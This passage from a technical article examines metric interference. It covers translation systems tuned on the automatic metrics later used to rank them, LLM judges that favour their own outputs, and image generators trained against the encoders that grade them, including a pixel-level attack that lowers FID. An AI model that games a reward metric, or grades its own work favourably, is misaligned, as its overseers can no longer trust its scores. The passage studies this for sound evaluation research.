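| English–Russian | 80.2 (2) | 83.4 (1) | 70.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 (2–3) | 92.9 (1–2) | 90.1 |
| English–Serbian | 92.2 (2–4) | 94.2 (1) | 88.7 |
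| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 (4–5) | 90.3 (1–3) | 87.3 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 (4–7) | 90.7 (1) | 82.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) | 87.5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) | 83.1 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) | 89.2 |
| English–Maasai | 4.8 (6) | 9.8 (1) | 9.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) | 78.5 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 (19) | 94.9 (1) | 92.6 |
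| English–Korean | −2.5 (1–3) | −2.7 (1–3) | −1.9 |
| Japanese–Chinese | −6.1 (3–7) | −4.4 (2) | −3.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning or tying for first among the machine translations in 14 of the 16 pairs. Among open systems with at most 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT won in 10 pairs. Its average on the first 11 rows of the table was 82.5, compared with 86.0 for Gemini. The automatic ranking had therefore put a good system first, but not the best one.

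AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every pair except Bhojpuri. In its paper, the team claims first place in all 31 pairs, although its own table gives an AutoRank of 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table also lists a chrF++ score of 40.6 for that pair, but in the organisers' results that was Gemini's score, and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 28.8.

### Whether tuning explains the gap

The organisers suggest the drop may be due to Shy-hunyuan-MT's training on xCOMET and GEMBA. The separate scores for English–Czech fit that explanation. More negative MetricX scores are worse here.

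| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A | GPT-4.1 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead, including the two it hadn't trained on. This is what one would expect if tuning to one metric also distorts related ones. The language-model judges rated Gemini slightly ahead, as the human raters did. But the judges also rated GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the human raters did not, and GPT-4.1 was grading its own translations.

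The largest gaps in the human scores probably have other causes. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic where the task asked for the Egyptian variety, and annotators gave several of them scores near zero. A metric can't penalise this mistake if its input doesn't specify the required variety, whether or not the system was trained on that metric. For Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, even the professional translation scored under 10, and annotators barely agreed (correlation 0.17).

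Human judgments were also noisy in some of the larger languages, with agreement between annotators of only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. People judged only about half of the test material, selected because the systems' translations of it differed most, while AutoRank covered all of it. Still, noise alone would not consistently favour Gemini. For English–Serbian, a researcher re-annotated 40 documents, counting especially natural phrasing as well as errors. Gemini again came first, with Shy-hunyuan-MT second.

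Using metrics to choose translations didn't always hurt a system's human ranking. Algharb, which used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to pick outputs by metric score, came first with human raters for English–Chinese, although AutoRank had placed it behind Shy-hunyuan-MT, Gemini and another system. Tuning may have improved Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations while raising its automatic scores even more.

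Interference is the most plausible explanation for the consistent first places, particularly since Tower had shown the same pattern in 2024. But nobody has measured how large the effect was. That would require human ratings of the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and the team's paper gives only automatic scores.

### WMT26 and language-model judges

The organisers changed their procedure for the next contest, held in October 2026. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics. The only planned exception was for obviously bad outliers (WMT, 2026).

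WMT26 also tested metrics against human ratings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its newer translation models, reproduces some of the results for eight language pairs. The segment column shows how well a metric predicts differences in quality between translations of the same text, and the system column gives soft pairwise accuracy.

| Metric | Segments | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
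| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET, largest version | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

chrF, which counts characters shared with a reference translation, ranked systems better than every embedding-based metric in the table. This may be due to either widespread tuning on COMET and related metrics or the references themselves. According to WMT's task description, the references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, which may affect chrF and COMET differently.

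The strongest language models were clearly the best judges, while an older one, Llama 3.3, did worse than chrF. This is a change from the previous year, when *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that large language models ranked whole systems well but standard reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual segments.

Developers have responded by replacing trained metrics with judges. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) argues that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Tencent now relies mainly on TransRubric, its own instructions for a judge to list errors and give a score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric averaged 0.832 on the WMT26 test, almost the same as the plain Gemini judge.

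Language-model judges can also cause interference, as the Prometheus experiment showed, and developers already use them to choose translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models compare candidate translations in pairs and vote for the best. A similar judge used to evaluate that system might overrate its output.

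Tencent's results may reflect a related bias. Tencent compared translation models using TransRubric with two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself, in its slower reasoning mode, received the highest average, 94.1. When an OpenAI model graded the same translations with GEMBA instructions, DeepSeek came fourth, 0.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The top four were so close under GEMBA that their order means little, but DeepSeek's lead of about 2 points on TransRubric came partly from its own grades.

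## Training image generators against the encoders that grade them

Tencent trained its translation model using reward scores much like those later used to rank it. Developers of image generators can train on the metric more directly, because every step from an image's pixels to a Fréchet distance is differentiable. A program can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score, then adjust the weights to lower the score. Developers can also use an encoder in training without using the score, by training the generator's internal features to resemble the encoder's.

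### Aligning internal features with DINOv2

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and in doing so their hidden layers develop features that distinguish objects. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, found that these features become more like DINOv2's as a model grows and trains for longer, but only slowly. Their method, REPA, trains the model to match DINOv2's features directly. Each training step works as follows:

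1. DINOv2 processes the clean image and returns a vector yₙ for each of its N patches.
2. The generator processes a noisy version of the same image. A small trained network converts its hidden state for each patch into a vector hₙ of the same length as yₙ.
3. The program lowers the combined loss, denoising loss − λ × (1/N) Σ sim(yₙ, hₙ), where sim is a similarity function and λ sets the weight of the alignment.

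The developer needs DINOv2 only during training. With REPA, the generator SiT-XL needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the quality it otherwise reached after 7 million. REPA also lowered its final FID from 2.06 to 1.80, and to 1.42 when the researchers applied guidance during only part of image generation. Aligning the first eight of the model's 28 layers was enough, which left the later layers to work on fine detail.

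The improvement seen with REPA extends beyond metrics related to DINOv2. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* gives Fréchet distances from six encoders for SiT-XL with and without REPA. With REPA, the distance was 46% lower for DINOv2, the largest drop, but also 33% lower for Inception-v3 and 28% lower for CLIP. The two versions used different guidance settings, so REPA may not account for all of the improvement.

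### Why one batch is too small

Jiawei Yang and colleagues take the first route in the same paper. Their method, FD-loss, further trains a finished generator to lower a Fréchet distance. Earlier attempts computed the distance from a single training batch, which is far too small. Inception-v3 produces 2,048 features, but a batch of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 independent directions around its mean, so the estimated covariance is zero in at least 1,025 directions, whatever the generator does. Generating 50,000 images at every step and calculating gradients through all of them would require too much computation.

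FD-loss estimates the distance from many images but calculates gradients only through the newest batch. In one version, a queue stores the features of the last 50,000 images, say, and each new batch replaces the oldest entries. In the other, the program keeps running averages of the features and of their products, from which it can recover the covariance. For the mean, the update is

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch,

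where β is slightly below 1.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 4 in real images and 5 in the generator's recent output, but the newest batch happens to average 3.5. On its own, that batch would wrongly push the generator to raise the feature. With β = 0.9, the running mean becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 4.85, which is still above 4, so the update lowers the feature.

Yang and colleagues tested this on pMF-B, a generator that produces an image in a single pass, using Inception-v3 as the encoder. Training on single batches worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89 and a running average with β = 0.999 lowered it to 0.81. A queue can also be too long, because its oldest entries come from a generator that has since changed; with 500,000 images, FID was 1.22.

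### One generator, six encoders

To check whether such gains are real, the researchers defined FDr6. For each encoder, they divide the generated images' distance from the ImageNet training set by that of 50,000 real validation photographs:

FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training).

FDr6 is the average of this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. SigLIP2, like CLIP, was trained on images with text. Real validation photographs score 1. The division is necessary because raw distances differ greatly in scale between encoders. For the validation photographs, the distance is 0.04 with MAE and 56.87 with ConvNeXt. A Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so a ratio of 4 means roughly twice the separation.

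The next table shows pMF-B after training on one encoder at a time, and on three together. Lower is better throughout.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 | 1.64 |
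| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 | 4.89 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 | 7.71 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 | 0.94 |

For each of the five training encoders, the generator trained on that encoder alone scores best on it. This is metric interference, the same pattern as with the translation filters. Training on Inception cut the Inception ratio by 76% but the average of the other five ratios by only 20%. Training on SigLIP2 raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but cut FDr6 from 13.70 to 5.85. More than half of that cut came from the SigLIP2 ratio, though the average of the other five also fell, by 38%.

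Inception and ConvNeXt seem to form one group, since training a generator against either one improved its scores on both, while training against DINOv2 or SigLIP2 made both scores worse. Yang and colleagues point out that Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while the other two are transformers. But Inception and ConvNeXt were also both trained with ImageNet labels, which could explain the grouping equally well.

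The researchers inspected the images and judged that the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best ones. Generators trained against the newer encoders produced objects with better structure, in their view. They did not have raters vote on this comparison.

Training on Inception alone can also make the other scores worse. The generator JiT normally needs 200 passes through its network to make an image. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn it into a one-pass generator. With Inception as the only encoder, FID fell to between 0.72 and 0.76 for all three model sizes, but FDr6 rose for every size, from 7.66 to 10.18 for the largest.

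### How far Inception scores can go

In a stress test, the researchers trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with 100 times the usual learning rate. One of these was the Inception Score, an older metric that is high when Inception-v3 confidently assigns each image to one category and the whole set covers many categories. The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr6 was 50.66.

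This learning rate is extreme, so the test shows that poor pictures can score well, not that ordinary tuning produces them. But the researchers report that early experiments repeatedly gave similar results, with poor pictures and FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1. A careful developer would at least be suspicious of an Inception Score almost three times that of real photographs, but not of an FID of 2.09.

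### Real photographs with a worse FID

FID on ImageNet measures distance from the training images, so even other real photographs don't score 0. The validation photographs score 1.68. About a dozen existing generators score lower, and the best ones reach 0.72 after training with FD-loss. A score below 1.68 means only that the average features and covariance of the generated images are closer to the training set's than those of the validation photographs are, not that the images are more real than photographs.

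Yang and colleagues then had 17 participants compare pairs of 3 × 3 image grids, both from the same ImageNet category, and choose the grid with higher visual fidelity. The participants cast 2,929 valid votes, with ties counted as half a win for each side. One part of the study compared three generators with real validation photographs. The most successful generator was pMF-H, a larger version of pMF-B, trained with FD-loss on three encoders. Its FID was 0.77, less than half that of the photographs, but voters still preferred the photographs.

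### Testing FDr6 on the encoders left out of training

FDr6 is open to the same objection as FID, because the researchers' standard recipe trains on three of its six encoders: SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The *held-out encoders*, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, play no part in the training. The paper lists the ratio for every encoder, so readers can average the two groups separately. BAR-L and REPA-E are generators trained without FD-loss.

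| Generator | FDr6 | Three training encoders | Three held-out encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H, before FD-loss | 6.87 | 7.65 | 6.09 |
| pMF-H, after | 1.89 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| iMF-XL, before | 8.39 | 8.07 | 8.72 |
| iMF-XL, after | 2.45 | 1.70 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H, before | 7.66 | 6.25 | 9.07 |
| JiT-H, after | 2.65 | 0.85 | 4.44 |
| REPA-E | 3.04 | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| BAR-L | 3.57 | 3.80 | 3.35 |

The training improved scores by 79% to 86% on the encoders it used and by 51% to 63% on held-out encoders, so most of the gain carried over.

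Comparisons with other generators are less reliable. The trained JiT-H beats REPA-E and BAR-L on FDr6 but is clearly worse than either on the held-out encoders. The trained pMF-H stays in first place, but on CLIP alone its ratio is barely better than BAR-L's (5.77 versus 5.98). REPA-E aligns its features with DINOv2, so DINOv2 is not truly held out for that generator. REPA-E still beats JiT-H on the average of ConvNeXt and CLIP. The held-out average is the better measure for comparing a generator trained this way with one that wasn't.

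### How independent the held-out encoders are

Held-out encoders are a good check only if they make different errors from the training encoders. CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned to match web images with text, and the run on SigLIP2 lowered the CLIP ratio more than the other four single-encoder runs did.

The problem may extend beyond closely related encoders. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models. For each photograph, they listed its nearest neighbours according to each of two models and counted how many appeared in both lists. If two lists of 10 photographs share 6, the agreement is 0.6. Models that performed well on more tasks agreed with one another more. Huh and colleagues argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or training task.

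If they are right, agreement between encoders is partly good news, because the features the encoders share reflect something real about images. But an additional encoder would also provide less new evidence than its different training task suggests. Strong encoders could also share blind spots, and then they would probably miss the same faults.

Later work disputes how far the convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a narrower version. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *From Plato to Aristotle*, larger models do become more alike in which items they place close together, but a measure of overall similarity largely stops rising with size after a statistical correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that similarity between independently trained networks varies a lot with training conditions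 and the measure used. A Fréchet distance depends on the mean and covariance of the whole set of embeddings, so two encoders can produce the same nearest neighbours and still give different Fréchet distances.

The six encoders in FDr6 disagree, since training on DINOv2 worsened the images' scores under Inception and ConvNeXt. A held-out encoder can therefore reveal some of the damage from training on another, but not faults that all six miss. Yang and colleagues believe such faults remain in their images.

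### FID as a reward for single images

FD-loss changes the generator's weights. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves a generator called MAR-B unchanged and trains a small separate network to choose the order in which MAR-B fills in an image's patches. The network can also discard finished patches for MAR-B to redo.

FID applies only to sets, so the researchers reward each image by how quickly FID would fall if slightly more of the set looked like that image. Take the earlier example with one feature, in which the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The reward for an image with the value z is then

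r = 2 − 2u − u²/2, where u = z − 1.

An image at 0 scores 3.5 because it moves the mean towards the target, while an image at 3 scores −4 because it moves the mean away and widens a spread that is already too wide.

Erbach and colleagues checked the result with FDr-5, which is FDr6 without Inception.

| Order of patches | Patches discarded | FID | FDr-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 13.69 |
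| Learned | 0 | 2.78 | 13.28 |
| Random | 32, at random | 3.80 | 12.82 |
| Learned | 32, learned | 2.70 | 12.47 |

The learned order cut FID by 32% but FDr-5 by only 3%. Redoing 32 random patches without a reward lowered FDr-5 by about twice as much. As Erbach and colleagues argue, the gains are not solely due to over-optimising the reward, since other scores improved too. But most of the drop in FID did not carry over to the other encoders.

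### Lowering FID with changes nobody can see

Adjusting the pixels themselves exploits FID even more directly. FID depends only on the mean and covariance of the features, and *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match both with a small set of points. The method places one point on either side of the mean along each independent direction of variation in the real features, and weights each pair in proportion to the variance in that direction.

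For example, suppose the real data have two features with mean (0, 0), variances of 3 and 1, and no correlation. The four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), with weights of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, have the same mean and covariance, so their Fréchet distance from the real data is 0.

For Inception's 2,048 features, this takes 4,096 points. Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of one image and adjusted the pixels of each copy to move its features towards a different point. The changes were visible only when the researchers magnified them 100 times. These false differences lowered the set's FID to 11.2% of its original value, though to a person it was still one picture repeated 4,096 times. A single repeated picture must start with a very high FID, so the final value could still be poor.

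The paper's proposed metric, MIND, replaces the Fréchet formula. It projects the features of both sets onto many random directions, sorts the values along each one, and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. It can therefore detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. Under the same attack, MIND fell to 31.1% of its original value, and a kernel distance like the one in CMMD fell to 12.2%. MIND was more robust than FID but far from immune. The attack was designed to match means and covariances, and one designed against MIND might lower it further. All these metrics used Inception features, so changing the formula did not remove the encoder's sensitivity to tiny pixel changes.

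### CLIP-IQA as a reward

Image super-resolution enlarges a small or blurry photograph and fills in plausible detail. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers reward such a model with CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to give an image a single quality score. They tested three super-resolution models on four sets of real photographs.

The CLIP-IQA score rose in all twelve combinations, while three other quality scores, MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE, fell in all twelve. On the two sets with original photographs, the outputs also moved further from the originals. The changes were modest. With the DiT4SR model on one of those sets, for example, CLIP-IQA rose from 0.550 to 0.596 and MUSIQ fell from 68.1 to 66.8. The example images had local artefacts and looked somewhat like paintings. Three methods of training on the reward gave the same pattern, so the reward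 itself is the likely cause.

Liu and colleagues blame the problem on CLIP-IQA responding weakly to small local faults. They replaced it with a reward model that also predicts a map of where an image is defective. To train that model, they made 30,000 images by pasting regions of super-resolution output into clean photographs, so they knew where the faults were. With the new reward, all four quality scores rose in every combination. People preferred DiT4SR trained this way to the original in 78.9% of comparisons for realism. They did not judge the versions trained on CLIP-IQA, so the evidence that those got worse comes from other metrics and examples.

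### Good judges can be poor targets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* that choosing the encoder that agrees best with people and training on it doesn't reliably work. They built six metrics that compare an image with a reference, all using the same formula but each with a different network. They measured how well each metric's scores correlated with human ratings of damaged images. Then they used each metric as the training loss for a super-resolution model and graded the outputs with four automatic quality scores on a scale from 1 to 100.

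| Network inside the metric | Correlation with human ratings | Output quality, metric alone | Output quality, with a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| CLIP | 0.701 | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| VGG-16 with random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 55.71 |

The network with random weights was the worst encoder for grading images but the second-best to use as a training loss. ResNet-50 ranked second-best for grading and second-worst as a loss. Training against CLIP gave a worse score than the 51.98 from a model trained only to match pixels.

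A likely reason is that the two tasks involve different images, which is another case of extremal Goodhart. An encoder used for grading only has to rank the kinds of damage in a test set. An encoder used as a training loss also has to penalise any new artefact that the generator would otherwise learn to produce, such as the checkerboard patterns that appeared in these experiments.

Adding a discriminator, as in a GAN, removed most of the differences. The five pretrained networks then scored within half a point of one another, and the random one scored worst. The choice of encoder may therefore matter less when something else in the training penalises artefacts.

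These grades came from automatic scores, which interference can also affect. When Zhang and colleagues combined the CLIP metric with a pixel-matching loss, the outputs scored highest of the six on LIQE, which is built on CLIP, and lowest on MANIQA.

### The case for training on encoders

Developers can still benefit from training on an encoder. In the other part of the FD-loss study, voters compared images that three generators made from the same initial noise before and after the training. They preferred the trained version of all three. The training also made one of them, a JiT model, much faster by reducing the passes it needed per image from 200 to one. For pMF-H, variety increased too, with the share of real images that resembled at least one generated image rising from 0.59 to 0.68.

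These generators all trained on three encoders at once, at a normal learning rate. A fault that one encoder ignores may still raise the distance measured with another. pMF-B got its best FDr6 with this combination, but even training it on Inception alone improved its scores from all five other encoders. Some optimisation can therefore be worthwhile even with a flawed metric, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law.

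The training moves a generator's output towards its reference images, whatever they look like. When Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on statistics from 60,000 stylised pictures made by GPT-4o, its output became similarly stylised. When they used 3 million web photographs as the reference, its output looked more photographic. A lower distance to the reference set is therefore an improvement only if the set contains the kind of image the developer wants.

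It is also unclear how long a developer should keep training the generator. The human votes compare a generator before and after training, and the stress test shows a run that went much too far. Nobody has had people judge a generator at regular intervals as its score improves, which would show when the pictures stop getting better.
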